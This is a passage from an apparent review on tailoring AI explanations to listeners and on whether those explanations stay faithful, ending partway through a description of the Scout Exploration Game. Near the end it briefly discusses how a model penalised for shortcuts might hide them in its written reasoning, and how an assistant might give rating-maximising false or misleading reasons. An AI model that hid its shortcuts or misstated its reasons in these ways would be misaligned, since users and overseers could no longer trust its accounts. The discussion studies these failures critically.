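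### Models that are interpretable by design

The strict opposite of a post-hoc explanation is a model whose own calculation people can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- a credit history that is too short, and at least one bad past trade
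- at least four bad past trades
- at least one recent delinquency, and a high percentage of delinquent trades

The full model could have hundreds of such conditions, but the lender needs to show a refused applicant only one that applies. That condition is the actual reason for the refusal, so the lender doesn't need a second program to approximate it.

Such models can work on real data. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), Chen, Lin and colleagues built one from about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. It adds up points for 23 features, grouped by subject, and a user can see every step. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted defaults on this dataset as well as black boxes did.

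Chen and colleagues also show how post-hoc explanations can confuse people. A credit agency might congratulate someone on using little credit and add that less is better, but also warn them that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Both notices may be accurate, but the person can't tell whether to open more accounts.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model. This is a good argument against using a simple model to stand in for the whole of a complicated one, but it is weaker against a true statement about one case. SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the refused applicant's score, and an income of £45,000 would get the loan. Both statements are true but incomplete. If the applicant earned £45,000 but owed another £1,000, the score would be 77, and the bank would refuse again.

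Rudin's case is also strongest for data such as income and debt, which already consist of meaningful features. An assistant that reads free text doesn't use a simple formula as a whole, but part of it could. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, for example, a formula turned a language model's estimates into a choice of flight. That choice was interpretable by design, although the model's estimates weren't.

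### Three questions that the usual contrast runs together

Contrasting "post-hoc" with "tailored" explanations mixes up three questions:

1. When and by what process does the explanation come about?
2. Does it depend on the listener?
3. Can the listener's reply change the decision?

The term "post-hoc" concerns only the first, and people use it in two ways. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines it by timing alone, as an explanation that comes after the event it explains. On that definition, the lender's rule is post-hoc if the applicant reads it after the refusal, even though it is the model's real calculation. An assistant's reason for picking a flight isn't post-hoc if the user reads it before the booking, even if a separate program made it up. Rudin uses "post-hoc" for a second model that explains the original model. How an explanation was produced is more useful to know than when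 it was given, because it affects whether the explanation can be wrong about the decision.

Combining the first two questions gives four possibilities:

| | Same for every listener | Chosen for this listener |
|---|---|---|
| **A separate method explains the finished decision** | SHAP's three contributions for the refused loan | A counterfactual about debt instead of income, because the applicant says that paying off the debt would be easier |
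| **The model's own calculation is the explanation** | The rule that led to the refusal, printed in a letter | The same rule, with a definition of "delinquency" for an applicant who doesn't know the word |

SHAP's explanations are post-hoc but not tailored to the reader. The contributions it lists differ between applicants because they depend on each applicant's finances, but a given applicant's list would be the same whether the reader was the applicant, a bank manager or an auditor.

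The counterfactual in the right-hand column is both post-hoc and tailored. Rudin points out that applicants need to know which change is easiest *for them*, and that a lender can't know in advance whether someone would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. The lender would have to ask, and the answer could change once the applicant tries to get a raise and finds out how hard it is. Rudin treats this as an objection to counterfactual explanations, but it is also a reason to combine them with elicitation.

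Some explanations are tailored to a type of listener rather than to an individual. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, note that methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals were not designed for specific users' needs. They recommend counterfactuals for customers and patients, who want to understand or contest a decision, and LIME or SHAP for developers and auditors. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) describes a language model that explains finished task plans differently to AI experts, experts in the subject and non-experts. In a study with plans for construction work, participants correctly identified the intended audience for 49.8% of the explanations, well above chance. This shows that the explanations differed noticeably, but not whether they suited their intended audiences.

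The third question is independent of the other two. A bank could send every applicant the same SHAP list with an appeal form, or write a tailored letter that says the decision is final. If an applicant replies that they paid off the debt last month, the bank can correct the figure and run the same formula again. Some systems go further and let replies change the formula itself. In the Scout Exploration Game, an experiment, people's feedback changes the goals of a team of simulated robots.

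### Explanations as answers to a particular person

Miller reviews social science research on how people explain things to each other. He treats explanation as post-hoc but argues that it should fit the listener. His main findings include that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

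Suppose the refused applicant's sister has the same income and credit history but no debt. She scores 80 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused them but not their sister, the whole answer is the debt, even though it had the smallest SHAP contribution. SHAP also uses a foil, the average applicant, but people rarely have the average applicant in mind when they ask why they were refused.

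Contrastive explanations can be easier to produce, since they need to cover only the differences between the fact and the foil. But people often leave the foil out. A user who asks "Why this flight?" may mean "instead of the cheaper one" or "instead of the one I took last time". The assistant has to infer the foil from what it knows about the user, or ask.

Explanations are selected because an event has far more causes than anyone wants to hear about. They are social because the explainer picks one or two causes based on what they think the listener already believes. Miller also found that causes usually satisfy people better than statistics. Telling the applicant that 70% of people with their income miss payments would probably help them less than telling them what the bank thinks they can't afford.

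### Mary explains a wet floor

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) turns the social part of this account into a definition. In its example, three housemates, Mary, Bob and Tom, all know that rain and a hole in the roof together make the floor wet. Mary and Bob found a hole in the roof while Tom was away. That night it rained and the floor got wet. Bob sleeps in a windowless room and didn't notice the rain. Tom came home in the rain but doesn't know about the hole.

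| | Knows about the hole | Knows about the rain | What Mary tells him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Yes | No | It rained |
| Tom | No | Yes | There is a hole in the roof |

Mary gives two housemates different explanations of the same wet floor, and each explanation would be useless to the other housemate. Under the definition, a statement α explains a fact β to a listener if, after revising their beliefs to include α, the listener believes β and their beliefs are consistent.

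An explanation that "revises" beliefs, as in Shvo and colleagues' definition, can replace a false belief as well as add a new one. The user who thinks the cheapest fare includes a suitcase needs a belief replaced, because the new fact contradicts it. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a similar definition for systems that explain themselves, but there the explanation only adds to what the listener believes.

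Mary's explanations are only as good as her beliefs about Bob. Shvo and colleagues consider three mistakes she could make:

- She forgets that Bob knows about the hole, so she tells him about both the hole and the rain. He hears more than he needs, but he understands.
- She confuses him with Tom and mentions only the hole. Bob still doesn't know that it rained, so the explanation fails.
- She thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, so she says nothing.

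Mentioning one fact too many is the least harmful mistake, so an assistant can often risk it when it isn't sure what its user knows. Shvo and colleagues also suggest that the explainer ask the listener, particularly when an explanation hasn't worked.

An assistant can also learn what to leave out. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose an agent that uses its memory of earlier interactions with a user to estimate which facts will be new to that person. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) proposes updating such estimates during the explanation, as EDGE did in the early 1990s. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) describes a method that tailors the form of an explanation by ordering its sentences according to how the user has organised information in the past.

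### Model reconciliation

Shvo and colleagues define when an explanation works, but they don't say how a program could find one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, offer a method for systems that make plans. They assume that a plan puzzles someone because that person's model of the situation differs from the system's, meaning they have different beliefs about the starting point, the goal, or what each action requires and does. The explanation should correct just enough of the person's model to make the plan look like the best one.

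Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. An observer who doesn't know that the robot could topple over if it moved with its arm out will think that tucking it in is a waste of time. The observer's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires the robot to crouch.
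- Tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The robot needs to mention only the first. Once the observer knows it, they could not come up with a better plan than the robot's.

To state this formally, let π be the system's plan, which is already the best one in the system's own model. Let H be the listener's model and H′ the same model after the explanation. The explanation is complete if

cost of π in H′ = lowest cost of any plan in H′

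The program searches for a complete explanation that makes the fewest changes to the listener's model. Every change must bring that model closer to the system's. The search starts with the listener's model, makes one correction at a time, and stops when the plan is the best available in the corrected model.

The same idea applies when the assistant picks a €110 fare that includes a suitcase, but the user believes that an €80 fare includes one too. To the user, the choice looks like a waste of €30. The assistant only needs to say "Adding a suitcase to the €80 fare costs €45", because that brings the cheaper fare to €125. It doesn't have to explain the airline's other luggage rules.

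Chakraborti and colleagues tested their program on standard planning problems, simulating the listener by deleting random parts of the system's model. In two of the three domains, the models differed in ten ways, and the shortest complete explanation contained one to three of these differences. In the third domain, it contained at least four of the five differences. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

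The shortest explanation can also fail once the observer learns more about the robot. If the observer finds out that moving requires the robot to crouch, but not that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, the robot's plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer explanation that no later correction can invalidate. Several explanations may be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some of them more than others.

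The method assumes that the system knows the listener's model and that the listener can plan as well as the system. Neither assumption is realistic for an assistant, which would have to estimate what its user believes. The program fully tailors its explanations to the listener but never changes the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the listener could negotiate instead of accepting the explanation, but they didn't build this into the program.

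A good model of the listener could also help a system deceive them. Mary could falsely tell Bob that Tom poured water on the floor, and this would still count as an explanation under the basic definition. Shvo and colleagues treat truthfulness as a separate standard for choosing among explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to match the system's own model, warning that a system could otherwise give explanations that are false by that model. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. This seems a bad choice for an assistant, because the user could no longer use the explanation to find out what the assistant got wrong.

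### Explaining a choice that depends on the user's preferences

Model reconciliation works well when the user is wrong about a fact, but badly when the assistant is wrong about what the user wants. If the assistant gives price too much weight, "correcting" the user's model would mean persuading them to care more about price. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) notes that preferences could count as part of the models to be reconciled, but it gives the user more control by taking a different approach, in which the user's question adds a constraint to the planning problem. For example, if a user asks why the assistant didn't pick a morning flight, the planner can look for the best plan that includes one, and the user can compare it with the original.

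Suppose an assistant has to choose between a €90 flight to Lisbon that lands at 11 p.m. and a €130 flight that lands at 6 p.m. It assumes that each hour of earlier arrival is worth €5 to the user. Five hours are then worth €25, which is less than the extra €40, so it picks the late flight. It could explain this in two ways:

- "Price had the largest weight."
- "I assumed you care more about price than arrival time; is that right?"

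The first explanation may be accurate, especially if the choice came from a simple formula. But the user can do little with it. They can't tell whether the weight came from their own past bookings or is the same for every customer. Even the word "largest" may mean little, because the size of a weight depends on the units. If the price were in cents instead of euros, its weight would be a hundred times smaller, but the choice would be the same.

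The second explanation is about something the user knows better than the assistant does. It also names a foil, since it implies that someone who cared more about arrival time might have got a different flight. The user can now:

- **confirm the assumption**, which gives the assistant better evidence than another cheap booking would
- **correct it**, for example by saying that an hour is worth €10 to them, so that the earlier flight becomes the better choice (€50 against €40)
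- **limit it**, by saying that price matters more on holidays but not before a meeting
- **correct the evidence behind it**, by explaining that they booked cheap flights in the past only because they never saw the faster ones

The refused applicant can only correct a wrong figure or change their finances to suit the bank's formula. An assistant's formula is supposed to represent what the user wants, so when the two differ, the formula should usually change.

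In model reconciliation, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes it, an explanation updates the person's estimate of the robot's own model. In the second explanation, "I assumed you care more about price" updates the user's idea of how the assistant is choosing, and "Is that right?" also lets the user update the assistant's idea of them.

"Is that right?" still makes it easy to agree without thinking, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment people accepted more mistakes on topics that the assistant had asked about. The assistant could borrow from counterfactual explanations and add that it would have picked the 6 p.m. flight if an hour were worth more than €8 to the user, since that flight saves five hours for an extra €40. A counterfactual about a loan changes the applicant's circumstances, whereas this one changes the assistant's assumption about the user, so the user can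 see how wrong that assumption would have to be to affect the booking.

None of this helps if the explanation has low fidelity and the stated assumption had nothing to do with the choice. The user can roughly test this by disagreeing. If they say an hour is worth €10 and the assistant still recommends the 11 p.m. flight without giving a new reason, either the assumption wasn't the real reason or the assistant didn't apply the correction.

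## Whether tailored explanations help users and match the system's reasoning

A user can like an explanation without learning anything from it, and can benefit from one that misdescribes how the system works. Whether tailoring helps therefore depends on which of four outcomes researchers measure:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of satisfaction, clarity or trust | The user says the reason for the late flight makes sense |
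| Predicting the system | Guesses about what it will do in new cases | The user knows when it would have picked the earlier flight |
| Relying on it appropriately | How often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice | The user approves a good booking and stops one without a suitcase |
| Deciding better | The quality of the final choice | The user gets a better flight than they would have without the explanation |

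Whether users like an explanation is easier to measure than whether it helps them or matches the system's reasoning, because researchers can just ask them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies in which people used explanations of AI systems. The explanations generally made people feel that they understood the system better, but tests of their understanding gave mixed results.

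*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows that how much people like an explanation can differ greatly from how much they learn from it. In its experiment, 189 US residents chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lives. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best age. One group got no explanation. Another got an empty one, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. A third got an informative one, for example that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

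In the final test, people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years after empty explanations and 2.9 after none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown which explanations helped people learn. The advantage of informative explanations over none was less certain, since it was significant for the bonus that participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.04) but not for the average error (p = 0.07).

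### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A test of appropriate reliance has to measure how people respond to both good and bad advice, because someone who accepts every suggestion a system makes will follow both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with two kinds of problem.

In a preliminary study of 27 people solving visual puzzles, an AI's explanations made participants more confident in their answers but not more accurate. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

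The results were very different for written logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, along with answers from ChatGPT-5, of which six were right and four were wrong. Each group saw different supporting information:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
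| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. Only the group given the model's own explanations scored higher, and that group still corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

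The difference may arise because a written argument, which readers can check against the question, is easier to verify than a description of a visual pattern. But the explanations of the puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or from heat maps, so the quality of the explanations may also have contributed. Everyone in a group saw the same kind of explanation regardless of what they already knew, so these experiments show that explanations can improve decisions, but they didn't test whether tailoring helps further.

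### X-ToM and the blurred photographs

*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to test tailoring, using a guessing game. A player sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for example, whether the person in it is walking or running. The player picks questions from a list, such as where the left arm is, and the program, which has the sharp photograph, replies by unblurring a circle of the picture, called a "bubble".

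The program keeps a record of what it has detected in the photograph and a separate estimate of what the player has understood so far. The estimate starts empty. After each question, the program updates it with Bayes' rule, using how often earlier players asked that question at a similar point. It then chooses the size, sharpness and position of the next bubble, and which part of its reasoning to show, such as whether it found a leg directly or inferred its position from the outline of the lower body.

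X-ToM's estimate of the player affects what it shows. To help someone decide whether a person was walking, a standard method picked the three areas that had most influenced the program, all on the right arm. X-ToM showed the left arm, the right arm and the lower body, which is more useful to someone who has already seen one arm.

Akula and colleagues trained the program on games with about 2,400 online workers. They also trained a version with no estimate of the player, then ran 500 test games with each:

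| Who chose the bubbles | Games solved | Bubbles per game |
|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| The same program without a model of the player | 77.1% | 28 |
| Three graduate students (100 games) | 78.9% | 6 |

The model of the player mainly saved time. The difference in games solved could be due to chance, but players needed less than half as many bubbles. The students needed even fewer, so the program often showed more than it had to.

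In a separate study, Akula and colleagues tested whether 120 psychology students could predict what the program would detect in new photographs. They called the score "justified trust", although it measures how often people correctly predict whether the system will succeed or fail. Students who had used X-ToM did significantly better than students who had seen only the program's answers. Students who had seen the answers with heat maps of influential areas did no better than those who had seen the answers alone.

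The students who used X-ToM rated its explanations as more useful and detailed, but not as more understandable. They could predict the program better but didn't feel that they understood it better. The reverse happened with Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles. But no group in the X-ToM study saw explanations that the program produced without its model of the player, so the students may have done better because the explanations showed how the program reasoned, not because it had tailored them.

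### What the listener model added in CX-ToM

A later experiment allows that comparison. In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) explained the decisions of a neural network that labels photographs. Their explanations, called "fault-lines", list the fewest features that would have to change for the network to give a different label. For example, the network labels a picture "goat" rather than "sheep" because the animal has horns and a beard but no wool.

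A network with many labels has too many such comparisons to show them all, so the program has to choose a foil, the label to compare against. Suppose the network has labelled a photograph "woman". If the user already knows that the network recognises people well but doubts that it can tell women from men, the program should compare "woman" with "man". If the user isn't sure that the network can recognise people at all, comparing "woman" with "deer" is more informative.

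Participants saw explanations for 25 photographs, then had to predict the network's label for eight new ones. One group saw fault-lines that the program had chosen with a model of the listener, and another saw fault-lines without that model. These are some of the "justified trust" scores:

| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts in computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
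| Best of the other existing methods | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines without a listener model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines with a listener model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Tailoring explanations with the listener model added 3 points for non-experts and 4 for experts. The full system added 51 and 46 points over no explanation, so tailoring accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from explaining the network with features people could name and by comparison with another label.

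Even the small gain is uncertain, because the groups had only 12 non-experts or 5 experts. Five experts with eight photographs each make 40 predictions, so 4 points would be less than two predictions if each photograph counted equally.

The listener model was also simple. The program learned from 15 people which comparisons tended to help at each point, and Akula and colleagues say they weren't trying to reconstruct anyone's real state of mind. A system with an accurate model of a particular user's beliefs might gain more from tailoring. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tailoring in general, but it shows why comparing a tailored explanation with a heat map can greatly overstate what tailoring contributes.

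### Preferences and performance in a simulated car

Tailoring an explanation to what someone likes can make their decisions worse. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator. Participants directed a self-driving car through a small city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained why with a sentence, a heat map or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no conditions).

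About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers marked each of these with an irrelevant reason and trained participants to watch for such reasons. An early report on the same project, *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), gives the example of advice to turn left because it is nearly noon.

Among the 30 people in the main version of this study, explanations written as sentences were the most popular, and people accepted wrong advice less often with them than with heat maps. Decision trees were the least popular and the slowest to read, but people who made a mistake with one were less likely to make another immediately afterwards. People didn't reliably do best with the format they liked best. In the early report on 17 people, over a quarter did at least as well with a heat map or a decision tree as with sentences.

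Silva and colleagues then built an assistant that balances the two aims. It keeps one set of probabilities for choosing a format the user likes, P, and another for choosing a format that helps them avoid mistakes, T. It combines them as

probability of each format = λ × P + (1 − λ) × T

A neural network predicts which way the user will turn. λ is its confidence if it predicts the correct turn, and 1 minus its confidence if it predicts a wrong one. Suppose a user likes heat maps but does best with sentences, so P gives heat maps 70% and sentences 20%, while T gives heat maps 10% and sentences 60%. If the network predicts the correct turn with 90% confidence, the assistant shows a heat map 64% of the time. If it predicts a wrong turn with 80% confidence, the assistant shows a heat map 22% of the time and a sentence 52% of the time.

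In a study of 60 people, each participant compared the balanced assistant with one alternative. The alternative that followed only their preferences got better ratings during the drive, but people accepted more of its wrong advice and took longer routes. Looking back, they seemed to think it had suited them less well. Participants apparently cared more about reaching the goal than about getting their favourite format.

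The balanced assistant also beat one that picked formats at random, but it did not differ significantly from one that gave everyone explanations in sentences. Silva and colleagues see this as a success, because their method did about as well without being told in advance which format was best. The result is also a reason to doubt that tailoring was needed here, although each comparison involved only a fraction of the 60 participants and could have missed a moderate difference.

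The method would be hard to use outside a simulator. The assistant needs information about the correct turn to judge whether a user is about to make a mistake, and a real assistant with that information would give the right advice. A real assistant's wrong advice also wouldn't come with an agreed warning sign.

### Fitting answers to a user's expertise

Choosing between a sentence and a diagram is a limited kind of tailoring. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) describes a system for chatbots that changes the content of an answer to fit how much the user knows about the question. The system estimates expertise separately for each question, because someone may know a lot about one part of chemistry and little about another.

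ExPerT estimates a user's expertise from both the wording of the question and the way the user typed it. For example, a computer science student asked the chatbot to explain everything about two methods of scheduling tasks. A language model given only the wording classified the student as a novice who wanted an overview. But the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, and ExPerT correctly rated them an expert. Typing speed also varies with tiredness, the keyboard and physical disability, so an assistant that relied on it could underestimate what some users know.

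Park and colleagues tested ExPerT with 40 students and 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. On a five-level scale from novice to expert, its estimates differed from the students' own by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 0.49 when it used only the wording of the questions. It was given ten earlier questions from the same student as examples, and did worse when the examples came from other people.

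In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to questions they had asked before. Satisfaction averaged 3.59 out of 5 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers tailored to ExPerT's estimate of the students' level and 4.01 for answers tailored to the level they had reported. The last two differ by so little that it could easily be chance, so the estimate seems good enough to use instead of asking students their level. In the larger original study, tailoring answers to the reported level raised satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36.

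These gains are in how much people liked the answers. The students in the original study also took a short quiz after each task, but they had seen both versions of every answer, so the quiz couldn't show which version taught them more. Participants in Shymanski and colleagues' study were just as satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing. An answer at the right level is probably easier to learn from, but to find out, researchers would need to give different people different versions and test them afterwards.

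ExPerT also explains subjects such as chemistry rather than its own decisions. A simplified chemistry answer can get the chemistry wrong, but an assistant explaining why it picked a flight can misstate how it made the choice.

### Testing fidelity

None of the four outcomes directly measures whether an explanation matches the system's reasoning. The driving study is an extreme case because the researchers wrote all the explanations in advance. The assistant found the best direction with a standard shortest-route search, and the program sometimes replaced it with the opposite direction. Explanations that mentioned the weather helped participants reject bad advice, although the program never considered the weather.

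Suppose an assistant says it chose the Wednesday flight because it lands before the user's meeting. Two tests would show whether that is true:

- **Change the stated reason.** Move the meeting to Friday and run the assistant again. If it never changes its choice in cases like this, the meeting probably wasn't the reason.
- **Change something the explanation leaves out.** For example, raise the commission that the airline pays. If the choice changes, the explanation omitted something that mattered.

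Asking people to predict a system's choices tests only indirectly whether its explanations match its reasoning. For example, a system might say it chose a flight because it lands before the user's meeting, when it actually chose the flight that pays the highest commission. If the same flight always meets both criteria, people who believe the false explanation will predict the system's choices correctly until the highest-commission flight lands too late for the meeting.

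By these standards, CX-ToM's fault-lines seem fairly faithful to the network's reasoning. The program finds them by altering the network's internal activations and searching for the smallest change that gives the other label, so it tests each explanation on the network itself. But a feature such as "wool" is a cluster of similar image patches, and the name people give the cluster may not match what the network responds to. Akula and colleagues also removed noisy features and fault-lines by hand, so participants may have seen clearer explanations of the network than the program would produce on its own.

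Researchers who study theory of mind in robots rarely test fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the system's reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, checked eight such studies against seven criteria for good explanations. All eight met the criteria for being concise and plausible, two met those for being stable and consistent, and none met the fidelity criterion.

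However, the criteria were rough. Any study that tested people counted as having assessed whether its explanations were concise and plausible. Any study with at least 100 participants counted as having assessed whether similar situations got similar explanations (stability and consistency), even if its robot gave those participants contradictory reasons.

The review's standard for fidelity measured its subject more directly than the other standards did, because it required researchers to examine the robot's internal reasoning. The finding that none of the eight studies did this is therefore more believable than the other scores. But it isn't a fair criticism of all eight, because some weren't mainly about explanations. One, for example, was about whether people attribute mental states to robots at all. The review is good evidence that this small group of studies did not test fidelity, but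 it doesn't show that their robots' explanations were false.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can explain its answer in whatever style the user likes, which makes the explanation easy to tailor but hard to check against the model's reasoning. Earlier research found that these explanations don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations are still useful.

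Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a slightly different question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers made their predictions without GPT-4's explanation, then again with it.

With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence that they could predict it rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the small gain in accuracy may have come from considering the same question a second time.

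The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some explanations misled people. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly took this to show what it would say about police officers.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may describe themselves better. But training could also make a model's account of itself less accurate. If developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to its written reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them. Anyone who judged it by its written reasoning would then wrongly think the penalty had worked.

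The same problem could arise with explanations for users. If training rewards a model for giving reasons that people like, the model may change the reasons it gives without changing how it decides.

### Whether tailoring costs fidelity

One argument for a trade-off is that tailored explanations leave things out. A complete explanation of why an assistant chose a flight might include forty fares, the user's past trips and the order of the search results. A tailored one includes only one or two of these, so it reflects less of the assistant's reasoning.

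But an explanation that is the same for everyone also leaves things out, unless it is too long to read. An omission matters only if it gives the particular listener a false belief. When Mary explained the wet floor, she left out only the cause that each housemate already knew. A standard explanation that mentioned only the rain would not have helped the housemate who already knew about the rain. Selecting among true reasons can therefore make a listener's beliefs more accurate, if the system is right about what they already know.

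The danger comes from what the system selects for. Suppose an assistant has searched only three airlines and found a €110 flight that lands the night before the user's meeting. These are three things it could say, with invented average ratings from users:

| Explanation | True? | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's the cheapest flight on any airline" | No | 4.6 |
| "It lands the night before your meeting" | Yes | 4.2 |
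| "I searched only three airlines" | Yes | 3.1 |

An assistant that maximises ratings will give the false explanation. If its designers allow only true statements, it will mention the meeting, which is fine for most users. But a user who assumes that it searched every airline will still think that no cheaper flight exists. That user also needs the least popular explanation, that the assistant didn't search every airline. Requiring every statement to be true is therefore not enough, because a true reason can leave a false assumption uncorrected.

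Satisfaction can still be part of the goal if something else limits it. In training, X-ToM's reward at each turn was

reward = (1 ÷ turn number) × exp(success × confidence × satisfaction ÷ cost of the bubbles)

Success is scored +1 if the player answers correctly and −1 if they don't, and players rate their confidence and satisfaction from 1 to 5. Higher ratings raise the reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, so for a given turn and cost, the program's reward is lowest when a player is wrong but confident and satisfied. This sensibly discourages empty reassurance. But the reward depends on whether players understand the photograph, and an assistant that explains its own choices would need a reward that depends similarly on whether users understand the assistant.

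### Comparing two listeners

To test whether tailoring has distorted an explanation, researchers could explain one decision to two different people and ask both to predict what the system would do in other cases. The explanations can differ in wording and detail, but they shouldn't lead to opposite predictions.

Take the assistant that picks a flight landing at 11 p.m. over one that lands at 6 p.m. and costs €40 more, because it values each hour of the user's time at €5. It might tell a travel manager that it valued an hour at €5 and that the earlier flight cost €8 for each hour saved. It might tell an occasional traveller only that it assumed arriving five hours earlier wasn't worth €40 to them. The researchers then change the price difference:

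| Extra cost of the earlier flight | Travel manager predicts | Occasional traveller predicts | Assistant picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | Late flight | Late flight | Late flight |
| €30 | Late flight | Can't tell | Late flight |
| €20 | Early flight | Can't tell | Early flight |

The simpler explanation supports fewer predictions, but none of them is wrong. If the assistant had told the traveller that it always picks the cheapest flight, the traveller would have predicted the late flight at €20, while the travel manager predicted the early one. Those predictions conflict, so at least one of the explanations would have been misleading.

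Agreement between the listeners wouldn't show that the explanations were true, since an assistant could tell both of them the same falsehood. The researchers would also have to run the system on the new cases, as in the last column, and include cases that change things neither explanation mentioned. They should let people answer "can't tell", because otherwise a guess would look like a prediction that the explanation supports.

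Listeners may also disagree because of what they believed beforehand. Hong and Roth's design helps with this by collecting people's predictions before and after they saw the explanation. The choice of test cases also matters, because the accuracy of predictions made with explanations ranged from 40% to 84% depending on how the researchers had altered the question. A few easy cases could therefore make almost any explanation look good.

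Using language models as the listeners would be cheaper, but they may not react as people do. When Hong and Roth gave a language model the same prediction task, its answers matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and explanations improved the models' accuracy far more than people's. Testing whether an explanation misleads people therefore requires human participants.

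## The Scout Exploration Game, a test of two-way communication about preferences

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used the Scout Exploration Game to test both how well a system learns what someone wants and how well its explanations work. Most of the experiments so far tested only one of these. Students directed a team of simulated robots. The robots learned the students' priorities from feedback and used what they had learned so far to explain their plans. A player who understands why a robot chose a plan can give more useful feedback, which should improve the next plan.

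### How the game works

The player commands three robot scouts on a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have to find a safe path from the bottom right corner to the top left, and they can see what a tile contains only when they get close to it. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks.

These goals conflict, since a detour to collect gold takes time. The player's screen shows how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts can't see these weights and start by assuming 25% for each goal. Each round then has four steps:

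1. Each scout proposes a path, which the player sees on the map.
2. The player accepts or rejects each of the three proposals.
3. The scouts update their shared estimate of the weights.
4. A scout whose proposal the player accepted follows it as far as it can. The others make new plans with the updated weights and carry them out without asking again.

The last rule prevents players from controlling the scouts directly by rejecting one path after another until they get exactly the one they want. The scouts therefore have to learn the weights to satisfy the player.

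A path often serves several goals at once. If a player accepts a path that is both short and close to some gold, the scouts can't tell which of the two the player liked. Likewise, the player can't tell from the path alone whether the scouts chose it for speed or for gold.

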